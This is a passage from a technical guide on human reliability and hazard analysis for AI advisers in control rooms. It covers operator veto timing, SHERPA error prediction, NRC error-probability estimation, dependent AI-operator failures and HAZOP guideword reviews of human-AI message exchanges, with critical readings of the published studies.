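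Showing the relevant readings beside the recommendation could shorten the check. In a design workshop that Lundberg and colleagues ran with air traffic controllers, the participants devised an assistant that looks for chances to send an aircraft on a more direct route. When the assistant finds one, it opens the existing conflict-checking tool with the route already displayed. The participants trusted the assistant to check for restricted areas, but not for conflicts with other aircraft. The controller would need about 10 seconds to confirm that the route was free of conflicts, though this figure comes from only five participants, one of whom had no operational experience.

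This division of the check also suits the plant adviser, but letting it choose all the evidence is risky. If a flow meter freezes, the same outdated reading could both prompt the recommendation and appear on the screen to support it, so the operator's quick check wouldn't reveal the fault. At least one item of evidence should come from an independent instrument, even if it takes a few seconds longer to find. Training can be a safer way to save time. Neerincx and colleagues recommend preparing and rehearsing routines for urgent situations, so that the team doesn't have to invent a response.

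The remaining choice is to let the software act unless the operator stops it. In the assistant prototypes that Lundberg, Klang and colleagues tested, every exchange had a timer and a default action if the controller did nothing. CODA's most active mode gave controllers 5 seconds to veto a transfer of work. Controllers in the final workshop called this "much too short" and said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until the software had started it. Only two expert controllers took part, and Veyrié and colleagues present the results as design requirements, not as evidence of performance.

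CODA handles only non-critical tasks, so the preferred times for it can't simply be used for a pressure vessel. If operators had 10 seconds to veto an action, the average operator would still be reading the plant adviser's message when the valve closed. Even with 15 seconds, the average operator would still be early in the check.

If closing the valve unnecessarily would do little harm, a conventional automatic control could close it at a set pressure and notify the operator afterwards. If an unnecessary closure could damage equipment, the designers would need to change the process to allow more time, for example by limiting the feed rate so that the pressure rises more slowly.

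## Predicting operator errors and estimating their probability

A timing analysis shows whether the operator has time to respond correctly, but not whether they are likely to do so. The analyst therefore goes back through each step in the operator's lane of the diagram and identifies what could go wrong. If the plant's risk assessment requires a figure, the analyst also estimates the probability of each error.

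### Conditions that make errors more likely

A performance-influencing factor is a condition, such as workload or display quality, that makes human error more or less likely. Analysts write these factors beside individual steps because the same condition can be harmless at one step and dangerous at another. A noisy control room hardly affects an operator who is reading a trend on a screen, but it could garble the colleague's answer about the recirculation line. For the plant adviser, the notes might look like this:

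| Point in the diagram | Condition | Error it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser watches the tank for hours | Poor situation awareness, because the operator has little to do | Operator doesn't notice that a reading has frozen |
| Operator compares the flow in with the flow out | Over-reliance on an adviser that is usually right | Operator skips the comparison |
| Operator accepts or rejects the advice | Under-use, after several false warnings | Operator rejects good advice |
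| Operator radios the colleague while alarms sound | High workload | Operator misses the withdrawal of the advice |
| Adviser pauses after losing a sensor | Confusion about the adviser's mode | Operator waits for advice that won't come |
| Operator takes over after months of good advice | Loss of skill | Operator forgets the recirculation line |

Over-reliance and a ringing telephone can both lead an operator to skip the comparison, but they need different remedies, so the table lists the condition separately from the error.

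Over-reliance and under-use both come from trust that doesn't match the quality of the AI. Bye points out that a user can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right. Making the AI more reliable therefore doesn't guarantee that operators will use it sensibly, and telling them to be more sceptical might reduce over-reliance but increase under-use.

Loss of skill is the hardest of these conditions to show on a diagram, because it develops over months and the diagram covers minutes. The analyst can mark the steps that operators would perform only if the adviser failed, and note when operators last practised each one.

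### Working through the errors with SHERPA

The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) gives the analyst a fixed list of errors to try against each step. It came out of the nuclear and petrochemical industries in the 1980s. Harris, Stanton and colleagues, in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, describe how it works. The analyst takes the lowest operations in the HTA and sorts each into one of five kinds:

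| Kind of operation | Example at the tank | Error types |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Close the inlet valve | Omitted; incomplete; mistimed; too long or short; too little or much; wrong direction; misaligned; right action on wrong object; wrong action on right object; wrong action on wrong object |
| Retrieval | Read the tank level | Information not obtained; wrong; incomplete |
| Checking | Compare the two flows | Omitted; incomplete; mistimed; right check on wrong object; wrong check on right object; wrong check on wrong object |
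| Selection | Accept or reject the advice | Omitted; wrong choice |
| Communication | Radio the colleague | Information not communicated; wrong; incomplete |

For each error that seems credible, the analyst describes what would happen, its consequence, and any later step at which the operator could recover. The analyst also grades how likely and how critical the error is, and suggests remedies. The likelihood grades are rough. Low means the error hardly ever occurs, medium means it has occurred once or twice, and high means it occurs frequently.

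Two rows for the plant adviser, with illustrative grades, might read:

| Operation | Error | Consequence | Recovery | Likelihood | Criticality | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Compare the flow in with the flow out | Check omitted: the operator accepts the advice because it is usually right | The operator acts on a frozen reading | At 3.2, if the screen shows the age of the reading | Medium | Medium | Show a second, independent flow reading beside the advice |
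| 4.3 Check that the recommendation still stands | Check mistimed: the adviser withdraws the advice just after the check | The operator cuts off the inflow while the level is already falling | None | Low | High | Block the valve command until the operator responds to the withdrawal |

The second row has no recovery because operation 5 only asks whether the level has stopped rising. A draining tank would pass that check.

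Human Reliability Associates propose extending SHERPA to AI agents. Once the AI's operations are in the HTA, the analyst would look for three groups of failure. The first is failures of the AI, such as false statements and miscalculations. The second is failures of interaction, which include over-reliance, confusion about the AI's mode, and workarounds that defeat its safeguards. The third is design failures, such as giving people a monitoring task that nobody could do well.

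The proposal also adds performance-influencing factors, including how often the operator has to intervene, whether the AI states its confidence, and whether a partial failure is obvious.

This checklist is useful, though it mixes errors with their causes. Biased training data is a cause, misidentification is an error, and loss of skill is a condition that makes errors more likely. SHERPA's original list already covers much of what the adviser could do wrong, because a recommendation is a communication and the list includes missing, wrong and incomplete communications. It also includes mistimed actions and checks, but not mistimed communications, so an analyst could apply every error type to the adviser's message without considering correct advice that arrives 20 seconds late. Mistimed communication is the first type to add. Human Reliability Associates report no trial of their extension.

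### How well analysts predict errors

Harris and colleagues tested how well SHERPA predicts airline pilots' errors. They trained eight graduate engineers, none of them an expert in human factors or aviation, and gave them an HTA of an automatic landing, photographs of the controls and a demonstration on a flight simulator. The engineers predicted the pilots' errors twice, four weeks apart. Separately, 46 pilots of the same type of aircraft answered a questionnaire about errors they had made or knew colleagues had made.

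The researchers scored the predictions with a sensitivity index. Stanton and Baber, in *Error by design*, argue for this kind of scoring over asking users whether they like a method. With H for hits, M for misses, F for false alarms and C for correct rejections, the index is:

SI = ½ × [H / (H + M) + 1 − F / (F + C)]

A perfect analyst scores 1, and one who guesses at random scores about 0.5. The eight engineers averaged 0.68 on their first attempt and 0.71 on their second. Harris and colleagues put the correlation between the two attempts at about 0.7.

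They don't give a figure for agreement between engineers, but the individual scores suggest it was modest. In the first round, one engineer correctly predicted 38 of 104 errors, with 29 false alarms, while another predicted 83, with 86 false alarms. If a plant relied on one analyst, the number of errors on its list could vary widely depending on which analyst it chose.

Pooling the predictions probably helps with this problem, but the study doesn't show by how much. At least one engineer predicted 52 of the 57 types of error that pilots reported, and the pooled list had only 4 false alarms, which gives an index above 0.9. But every individual list had at least 27 false alarms, and adding another person's predictions to a list can't remove the false alarms already on it. The totals also differ, with 57 errors in the pooled comparison and 104 in most of the individual ones, so the researchers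 must have counted the two in different ways.

The pilots' reports are also an imperfect standard. The research team built much of the questionnaire from the same HTA that the engineers used, so errors missing from the HTA were less likely to appear in either list. The landing was routine, with no failures, and the pilots recalled errors rather than being observed making them.

The likelihood grades need particular caution. In the published extract, the likelihood of turning the heading knob instead of the speed knob is "medium", which means the error has happened once or twice. But 78 per cent of the pilots in the survey said they had made it. The survey doesn't give a rate per landing, but "high" seems a better grade for an error that most of them reported making.

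Harris and colleagues considered SHERPA the best method of its kind then available. Stanton compared four methods for predicting pilots' errors and found that HET gave the most accurate predictions. Pooling predictions from several analysts and methods did better than the other three methods, but not better than HET. Harris and colleagues say HET was developed specifically for aviation, which suggests that a control room might benefit from an error list written for its own equipment. Using two or three analysts is still sensible, provided they work separately before comparing their lists.

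### Operators with AI support in a simulated plant

An experiment at the Politecnico di Torino comes closer to the plant adviser. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, run a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms and three screens. They were divided into four groups with different support. The AI combined a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning and suggested actions in a box on the screen.

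Each participant faced three failures in the same order. First, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, so the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. Next, the nitrogen supply itself failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup while regulating a pump. In the last scenario, a temperature controller failed and the reactor was in danger of overheating.

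The researchers collected workload and situation-awareness questionnaires, answers to questions asked during each scenario, eye movements, heart rate and the simulator's logs. However, the results in the paper are the participants' ratings of how much each kind of support had helped:

| Group | Procedures | Alarms ranked by priority | AI | Alarm-priority support: first / third scenario | Procedure support: first / third scenario |
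|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | No | No | 2.81 / 2.19 | 4.14 / 3.62 |
| 2 | Paper | Yes | No | 4.38 / 4.14 | 4.33 / 3.48 |
| 3 | On screen | Yes | No | 4.27 / 3.68 | 4.23 / 3.32 |
| 4 | On screen | Yes | Yes | 4.43 / 3.62 | 4.26 / 3.10 |

In the clearest result, people without ranked alarms felt the lack of them in all three scenarios. The AI group didn't rate its procedures significantly higher than any other group rated its own, and in the second scenario it rated them significantly lower than the group with paper procedures and ranked alarms did. These ratings don't show whether the AI reduced errors. The paper describes the rating scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 7 in another.

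Amazu and colleagues conclude that adding the AI did not harm the rest of the interface. The analysis included only 21 people per group, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence for this conclusion. Ratings of the procedures fell in every group in the third scenario, but everyone did the scenarios in the same order, so the drop could be due to a harder problem, tiredness or both.

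The planned comparisons of awareness and performance will also need care. Some of the AI group's awareness questions were about the AI's suggestions, while the other groups answered questions about alarms. The performance grades are relative, since only the faster half of participants can count as "optimal" or "good". A "poor" participant may therefore still have kept the plant safe.

The follow-up paper by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), is more useful for predicting errors because it describes what they saw participants do. Several didn't immediately notice the AI's suggestions, and some skipped crucial steps while using it. Many preferred the on-screen procedures and turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure fully. Others tried to follow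 both, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI.

This is under-use, caused partly by a design that gave people two sources of instructions without showing how they fitted together. It also suggests that operators may turn to an AI when they have the least time to check it.

One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. In SHERPA's terms, this is the right action on the wrong object, the same type of error the pilots made with the heading knob. In the third scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none managed to while other alarms were sounding. The paper doesn't give counts for most of these errors, so analysts can use it to identify which errors to look for but not to estimate their probabilities.

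### From error types to a probability

Human reliability analysis identifies human failures and estimates their probability, so that engineers can include them in a risk assessment alongside broken pumps and stuck valves. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) sets out a method that staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed for this purpose.

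The analyst first describes the scenario, including a timeline, and defines the human failure event, for example "the operator does not close the feed valve before the relief valve opens". The analyst then identifies the critical tasks, those whose failure would cause the event. An interaction sequence diagram already contains most of this information.

Each critical task can fail through up to five cognitive failure modes, one for each mental function it may need. For the pressure vessel from the timing example, with illustrative probabilities, they are:

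| Failure of | In the example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The operator never notices the advice | 0.002 |
| Understanding | The operator misreads what is happening in the vessel | 0.003 |
| Decision-making | The operator rejects good advice | 0.004 |
| Action execution | The operator works the wrong control | 0.001 |
| Coordination between teams | Not needed here | None |

The last mode would apply at the tank, where the control room depends on a colleague near the pump.

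The probabilities come from tables in the NRC report. Three performance-influencing factors set the base values: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17 factors, which include staffing, training, the interface, interruptions and fatigue, adjust these values through weights. A factor either has no effect or makes an error more likely, so even an excellent display doesn't lower the estimated probability.

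The analyst combines the failure modes into Pc, the probability that at least one of them occurs:

Pc = 1 − (1 − 0.002)(1 − 0.003)(1 − 0.004)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.01

Pt is the probability that the response takes longer than the time available. NRC combines the two in the same way:

Overall probability of failure = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

With stable advice and independent step times, the timing calculation gave a Pt of 0.018, so the overall probability of failure is 1 − 0.982 × 0.99, or about 0.028. If the adviser revises its recommendation once, Pt rises to 0.78 and the overall probability is also about 0.78. Even an operator who never misread or misjudged anything would then fail 78 per cent of the time, so better training in reading the display would barely reduce the risk. The plant would have to prevent the revisions or give the operator more time.

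Analysts can also use the formula to find which uncertainty matters most. If the steps all slow down together, Pt is 0.14 instead of 0.018, and the overall probability is about 0.15. A team could spend weeks refining its estimate of Pc and still get the overall probability wrong by a factor of five because it hadn't checked whether slow steps occur together.

Multiplying the two terms assumes that timing and mental errors are independent, which they often aren't. A hurried check, for example, lowers Pt but raises Pc. The NRC's method partly accounts for this by including time pressure among the factors that affect Pc. The analyst still has to base both estimates on the same behaviour, rather than a thorough check for one and a hurried check for the other.

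A language model used to fill in the worksheets may leave out parts of the analysis. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 apply the NRC's method to a ruptured steam generator tube. Two experts in the method found that the model's analysis contained a lot of reactor knowledge but left out the scenario account, the timeline and the task analysis, and mixed in terms from other methods. The test covered one model and one type of accident, and newer models may do better.

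In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (2026), Hildebrandt proposes making the language model complete one structured record at a time and mark any claim that lacks evidence. The record for a critical task includes who acts, the cue, the action, the coordination it needs and its timing. An analyst would enter much the same details for a step in the sequence diagram, so a team with a good diagram would already have most of the record.

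### Whether the data fit work with an AI

The error probabilities come from people working without an AI adviser, so they may not apply to people working with one. Unlike an operator reading a pressure gauge, an operator reading a recommendation has to judge whether to believe it as well as read it correctly. The NRC did draw its data from a broad base of nuclear operations and simulators, other industries, published experiments and expert judgement, and it describes the method as technology neutral and suitable for digital control rooms.

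Bye thinks analysts can still use existing methods. He agrees that digital systems and automation can create new ways to fail, but doubts that AI adds more, because the person's role matters rather than how engineers built the machine. Most modern methods start from the person, so he thinks they apply to that role whatever the technology.

Bye's argument works well for classifying errors but less well for estimating their probability. A missed suggestion is a failure of detection, and confusion about the AI's mode is a failure of understanding. But none of the NRC's 20 factors is trust in an automated adviser, so an analyst who expects over-reliance has to represent it through another factor, such as training or the transparency of the system. Two competent analysts could choose different factors and get different probabilities. Analysts can therefore use the categories now, but to estimate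 the probabilities they need evidence from operators working with the actual assistant.

Aviation specialists have been more sceptical of such numbers, even without AI. Harris and colleagues cite guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration suggesting that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of crew error, and they restricted their study to identifying errors. A reasonable compromise is to calculate a range. With Pt at 0.018, raising Pc from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the overall probability from about 0.03 to 0.12. The exact figure matters little if the design is acceptable at both ends of the range, but if it is acceptable only at the lower end, the team needs better data before relying on the result.

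### When the AI and the operator fail together

The more serious objection is that the AI's failures and the operator's are not independent. Suppose the plant adviser gives wrong advice once in 100 recommendations, and an operator working alone misjudges one situation in 100. If these errors were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 recommendations, which would make the operator seem an excellent safeguard.

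The correct calculation multiplies the chance that the advice is wrong by the chance that the operator accepts it when it is wrong. The second number could be far higher than 1 in 100. A frozen flow meter misleads both the adviser and the operator, and the advice gives the operator a reason to stop looking for other explanations. If operators accepted wrong advice about half the time, roughly the error rate for misleading advice in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, the joint failure would occur once in 200 recommendations, 50 times as often as it would if the two errors were independent.

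The figure of one half is probably too pessimistic for trained operators, and the experiment took place outside a control room. Dependence can also help if the adviser signals doubt when its data are poor, because operators might then check its advice more thoroughly in the cases where it is likely to be wrong. A plant could estimate the figure for its own operators by including some wrong advice in simulator sessions and counting how often they accept it.

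Human reliability analysts already deal with a similar problem when one human failure makes the next more likely. The NRC has a model for identifying how the first failure changes the circumstances of the second action, including its failure modes and performance-influencing factors. An analyst could treat the adviser's error as the first failure and then reassess the operator's task, given that the information is now unreliable, the situation may be unfamiliar, and the operator sees a recommendation for the wrong valve. This stretches the model, because the NRC designed it for two human failures, but it is better than multiplying the two error rates as if the errors were independent.

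### Treating operator and AI as one system

If operator and AI failures depend on each other, it may be a mistake to analyse them separately. The review *State of science: evolving perspectives on human error* argued in 2021 for moving from individual error to the failure of whole systems. In 2026, Bye asked whether analysts can assess the AI by itself or should treat the human-AI team as one system. He did not propose a method for the second option, and his confidence in existing methods applies to the human part.

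Analysts can start by changing the definition of the failure from "the operator misses the withdrawal", which places it in one lane of the diagram, to "the valve closes on advice that no longer holds", which covers the whole exchange. To estimate the probability of this failure, the analyst has to consider how often the adviser withdraws advice, whether the withdrawal reaches the screen, and how the operator responds after seeing the original recommendation. The remedies then include changes to the adviser as well as more training for the operator.

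A more ambitious proposal is to simulate the team. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that reliability comes from how people in a control room interact, and that methods built around one operator can't capture it. They had three language-model agents play senior, middle-ranking and junior members of a crew, then fed them the events of the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents. Their measures included how long the crew delayed a decision and how often its members kept quiet about their concerns.

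In the Three Mile Island simulation, the delay averaged 134.8 minutes, compared with 138 in the real accident. This close match is partly a result of the simulation's design. Another agent monitored the conversation and gave the crew hidden corrections when they began to recover in a way that didn't fit the history, and the instructions for each role described how that person tended to behave under stress, including how readily they deferred to authority. Even so, only 43.5 per cent of the Three Mile Island checks and 52.6 per cent of the Chernobyl checks passed the researchers' test of plausibility.

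The crews in these simulations represented people only. To study the plant adviser this way, researchers would need to add an AI member and show that bad advice misleads a language model playing the operator about as often as it misleads a real operator.

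## Reviewing each exchange with guidewords

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines how any part of a design could depart from what the designers intended, whereas SHERPA examines how an operator could get a particular operation wrong. HAZOP therefore covers correct advice that arrives too late, which SHERPA's list of communication errors leaves out. The team works through the interaction sequence diagram one arrow at a time, using guidewords such as "no", "late" and "other than" to prompt ideas.

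The chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in Britain in the early 1960s. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI had found that the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who was in the team, and wanted a more formal procedure. Chemical companies widely adopted HAZOP after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people. The current international standard is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

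### From pipes to messages

In a chemical plant, the team combines each guideword with a property of the process, such as flow or pressure. ASEMS gives the example of a tanker pumping fuel to a ship. Combining "no" with "flow" gives the deviation "no flow", which a closed valve before the pump could cause. The pump would then run dry and might leak fuel into the sea or start a fire. The existing safeguards are the operators' training and a stop button near the pump. The team recommends a device that stops the pump automatically.

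An exchange between an operator and an AI happens in steps, like a batch process. For such processes, ASEMS advises teams to find out the state of the equipment at each step, the condition for moving to the next step, and any time limit after which an alarm sounds or the process stops. A good interaction sequence diagram contains the equivalents, including the silence rule. The guidewords also adapt easily to steps. A University of Idaho textbook lists deviations in time such as a skipped step, an extra action and an action at the wrong time.

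The leader picks an arrow and states its purpose. The team then tries each guideword, and for every believable deviation it records the cause, the consequence, the existing safeguards and any action needed. For the message that withdraws the plant adviser's recommendation, part of the worksheet might look like this:

| Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
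| No | The old advice stays on the screen | The connection to the screen fails | The operator checks the screen, sees the old advice and closes the valve | None | Show when the connection is lost |
| Late | The advice disappears just after the operator's last check | New readings arrive between the check and the valve command | The operator closes the valve on old advice | None | Have the control system check the advice again when it receives the command |
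| Other than | The wrong recommendation disappears | Two recommendations are open | The operator leaves the inlet open while the tank fills | The operator may see the level rising | Keep withdrawn advice visible, crossed out, with the valve's name |
| More | The advice disappears and returns repeatedly | The prediction hovers around the threshold | The operator stops looking at the adviser | None | Use separate thresholds for giving and withdrawing advice |

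Because "no" and "late" have the same consequence here, a hurried team might merge them and choose a remedy that works for only one. For example, a lost-connection warning wouldn't help with a withdrawal that arrives a second too late over a working connection.

Some rows will need information that nobody in the room has. According to ASEMS, the aims of a HAZOP include recording what the team needs to find out before it can decide, and making sure that someone carries out the agreed actions.

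### Who should take part

Stroeve and colleagues list a chair, a secretary, a system designer, an engineer, an operator and a human-factors expert as members of the study team. ASEMS also requires the leader to understand the process in some detail before the study begins. The standard now also calls for a dedicated team, which Primatech's *Comparison of HAZOP Application Guide* (2017) takes to mean that members give the study their full attention. This can be hard to arrange in a control room, because the most useful operators are often the hardest to spare from their shifts.

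A team reviewing an AI adviser also needs someone who knows how the model works and what its training data covered. Without that person, the team can still ask what would happen if the adviser recommended the wrong valve, but it would have to guess why the adviser might do so and how often.

### Guidewords for diagrams

Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, gives analysts a more exact set of guidewords. The Unified Modeling Language (UML) is a standard set of diagrams for designing software and other systems. Guiochet applies guidewords to three of them:

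- A use case describes one service the system provides, with the conditions that must hold before, during and after it.
- A sequence diagram is much like the interaction sequence diagram.
- A state machine shows the system's modes and the events that move it from one mode to another.

One of Guiochet's examples is MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps frail patients stand up. One condition for standing up is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guideword "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position. The patient may then fall. The use case has nine conditions and Guiochet has six guidewords for conditions, so the analyst considers 54 deviations.

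For messages, Guiochet identifies five features that can deviate, shown here with examples from the plant adviser:

| Feature | Guidewords | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order | No, other than, as well as, more than, less than, before, after, part of, reverse | A withdrawal arrives before the recommendation it cancels |
| Timing | As well as, early, later | The recommendation arrives 20 seconds late |
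| Sender and receiver | No, other than, as well as, reverse, more, less | The adviser sends a withdrawal that never reaches the screen |
| Condition for sending | No, other than, as well as, part of, late | The adviser recommends closing the valve when the level is steady |
| Content | No, more, less, as well as, part of, other than | The recommendation leaves out the reason |

Guiochet reports results from three projects. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI both involved mobile robots with arms that worked near people in factories. In each project, one analyst drew the diagrams, had experts check them, and then worked through the deviations largely alone. The analyst gave an interpretation only to the deviations that made sense for the system:

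| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-case deviations considered | 297 | 317 | 324 |
| Messages | 91 | 52 | 122 |
| Message deviations considered | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
| Message deviations interpreted | 589 | 163 | 87 |
| Message deviations that led to a recommendation | 274 | 85 | 36 |
| Hazards found by the whole analysis | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a person-month, which is modest for so many deviations. The PHRIENDS analyst interpreted 42 per cent of the message deviations, while the SAPHARI analyst interpreted only 4 per cent. The analysts' judgement probably explains some of the gap, though the systems also differed. SAPHARI still produced the longest list of hazards, so the number of deviations interpreted is a poor measure of a review's quality.

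For MIRAS, Guiochet compared the HAZOP-UML results with those of a preliminary hazard analysis, a simpler method that a safety analyst and robotics experts had applied in a workshop. The preliminary analysis found 6 of the 16 hazards on the final list, and HAZOP-UML found all 16. The list came from these two analyses, so it would omit any hazard that both missed, and 16 out of 16 is therefore not a detection rate. Guiochet accepts that no single method finds every hazard.

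The breakdown by diagram is more useful for a control room. The review of messages found 13 of the 16 hazards. It missed the robot shutting down during use, failing to switch to its safe mode, and getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The review of use-case conditions found all three but missed two hazards that the review of messages had found, including frequent false alarms. The review of the state machine found no new hazards but suggested further causes. A team that reviewed only the messages in its diagram could therefore miss conditions that don't appear in any message, such as whether the operator can still reach the manual valve control while the adviser is restarting.

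HAZOP-UML covers hazards that arise from the robot's tasks, not general machine hazards such as electrocution. The diagrams leave out environmental conditions such as poor lighting, which can change both the deviations and their consequences. Guiochet also says that extracting a list of hazards from the worksheets takes considerable expertise, because the same event can be a cause in one row and a consequence in another.

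PHRIENDS involved only one robot and one person, so the analyst didn't use the guidewords for sender and receiver. An analyst would need them more in a control room, where messages between the plant adviser, its screen, the operator and the colleague by the pump could go to the wrong place in several ways.

### The runway assistant's reviews

Kirwan and colleagues combined their sequence diagrams with SHELL, a model of what affects human performance. The name refers to software (here meaning procedures), hardware, environment and "liveware", or people. These correspond, in order, to the team's scenarios of a changed sequence, a failed connection, unannounced training flights and a shift handover. From the first scenario, the team concluded that the assistant has to adapt to what the controller does, and that the controller has to stay aware of what the assistant is doing. The other three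 led to the recommendations about connection status, manually added strips and handover briefings. The team reports that each analysis in their approach typically took one to five days, plus preparation.

SHELL helps analysts look beyond equipment faults, but it doesn't list the ways each message can go wrong. The hardware scenario covers a connection that fails completely. A guideword review would add a connection that delivers messages late, out of order or to only some of the strips.

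Stroeve and colleagues also describe a HAZOP held in the same project. It took one day at the air traffic organisation's offices in Madrid, between two rounds of simulator trials. The team included a chair and a secretary, both with human-factors experience; the assistant's product owner, who was also a tower supervisor; and three controllers who had used the assistant in the first trial. Stroeve and colleagues give the team's size as six in one place and seven in another.

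The team considered normal use, a shift handover, and a go-around that required major resequencing. It spent most of its time on normal use and applied the guidewords to each step of the diagram. In the two published examples, an aircraft is approaching too fast and catching up with the traffic ahead, or the assistant wrongly reports that it is:

| | Not done | Other than |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | The assistant doesn't detect the fast aircraft | The assistant gives a false alarm |
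| Causes include | Software fault; loss of radar data | Poor model of aircraft performance; biased data |
| Consequences include | Unsafe landing order; stress for a controller who notices late | Unnecessary reordering; more radio calls; possibly a dangerous order |
| Existing safeguards | The controller or flight crew notices the speed | The controller can take control of the sequence |
| Recommendations include | Simulate a failure and see whether controllers detect it | Wait briefly before reordering; consider an accept-or-reject function; train controllers to spot false alarms |

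The team judged the false alarm more serious because it could damage trust and lead to a more dangerous landing order. It didn't regard the missed detection as a safety problem, since the controller would reorder the aircraft anyway, though perhaps a little late. That seems optimistic, because the worksheet itself lists an unsafe landing order as a consequence, and a controller who had come to rely on the assistant might notice the speed too late.

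The safeguard against the false alarm is also limited, because the controller has no reason to take control of the sequence without realising that the alarm is false. The team recommended testing whether controllers notice the assistant's errors. According to Stroeve and colleagues, this was still untested after the simulator sessions in spring 2025.

Other guidewords produced more varied problems. Under "more than", the concern was that heavy traffic could set off one change of order after another, so the team considered limiting each change to three strips. The problems under "as well as" included a crew declaring a medical emergency or a fuel shortage, and those under "too late" included network delays. The controllers suggested using the assistant only intermittently, to keep their own skills. Stroeve and colleagues later compiled recommendations from all their assessments, including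 occasional work without the assistant and training in when its advice is less reliable, and the design team accepted them.

No data scientist took part in the HAZOP, so the team examined what the assistant displayed and how the controller reacted, but not how the software predicted landing times or calculated the order. The team considered wrong output, but no one on it could say which traffic or weather conditions would make such output likely. The supervisor's presence may also have made the three controllers less willing to criticise the product or admit to mistakes, although the organisers promised not to attach names to any finding.

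By the end of the day, the participants were confident that they could compensate for the assistant's failures. This shows that the review helped acceptance, but it is weaker evidence of safety because their confidence depended on controllers detecting errors.

Reviewers apply guidewords to messages already in the diagram, so they are less likely to notice a missing message. A checklist can help them find one. In a separate one-day session, the design team answered 95 requirements from HAIQU, a questionnaire about how people and AI work together. One requirement was about whether the user could get an estimate of uncertainty with the assistant's advice. The team answered no, and the later design recommendations included a certainty indicator.

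### Asking how the AI might fail

Teams that want to look more closely at the AI can use the questions about its output in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025). "Left shifting" means doing the analysis earlier in a project, while the design is still easy to change.

They use a diagram that earlier researchers developed. In it, the human and the machine each go through a loop of observing, orienting (making sense of what they observe), deciding and acting. The two loops may run at very different speeds. Every message enters the receiver's loop at the "observe" step, so receiving a message doesn't count as understanding it. For the plant adviser, a recommendation would go from the adviser's "decide" step to the operator's "observe" step, and the operator would still have to make sense of it before deciding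 what to do.

The analyst finds each point where the loops meet and asks six questions about the machine's output. The examples on the right are for the plant adviser:

| | Question | What the team might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable response? | Is the advice as good during start-up as in steady running? |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable responses follow a pattern? | Does the adviser usually act too late when the tank fills slowly? |
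| Variability | Does the same input always give the same response? | Would the same readings produce the same advice tomorrow? |
| Stability | How much does the output change after a small change in the input? | Could a flicker in one flow meter reverse the advice? |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report confidence? | What does the adviser do when two level gauges disagree? |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the design? | What happens if the inflow exceeds anything in the training data? |

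Variability is easy to confuse with instability. An adviser that always gives the same answer to the same readings has no variability, but it is still unstable if it reverses its advice when the level rises by a tenth of a per cent.

A second set of questions concerns the operator's intentions. The operator may use the advice as the designers intended, misuse or abuse it, or stop using it, which Larwood and colleagues call disuse. The analyst then traces each failure through the diagram, back to its causes and forward to its effects. Some steps make a failure worse and others reduce it. For example, if the adviser's output flickers, a display that waits for the advice to settle would reduce the problem, while a second program that reacts to every change could make it worse.

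Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic system, inspired by a December 2023 incident in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it earlier. In the example, an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land. The controller and the AI each work out where to put it in the landing sequence, and the controller then chooses between the two plans.

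The analysts list three ways the message carrying the AI's recommendation can fail: the recommended sequence may change too often, the controller may not be able to understand it, or understanding it may take too long. They find that a controller who can't understand the sequence may start to ignore the AI (disuse) or may follow its advice anyway (misuse). They also find that the lack of understanding could come from data near the limits of what the AI can handle, or from a sequence that keeps changing after small changes in the input.

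This affects the choice of remedy. Clearer wording would help if the controller found the explanation confusing, but not if the recommendation changed again before they had finished reading it. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the operator when the AI approaches the limits of its design, though they note these limits can be hard to detect. They also suggest monitoring for unusual patterns in how operators accept advice.

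The example shows how to use the method, but not how well it works. Larwood and colleagues did not test it on a working system or compare its findings with those of an ordinary HAZOP, and the failures in their published table all come from one interaction. They describe the questions as incomplete and leave the details of tracing to each project. The six questions are still a useful addition to a HAZOP because they help the team write something more specific than "software fault" in the "cause" column. A team could ask them once about each type of AI output instead of at every arrow.

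### Long worksheets and combined failures

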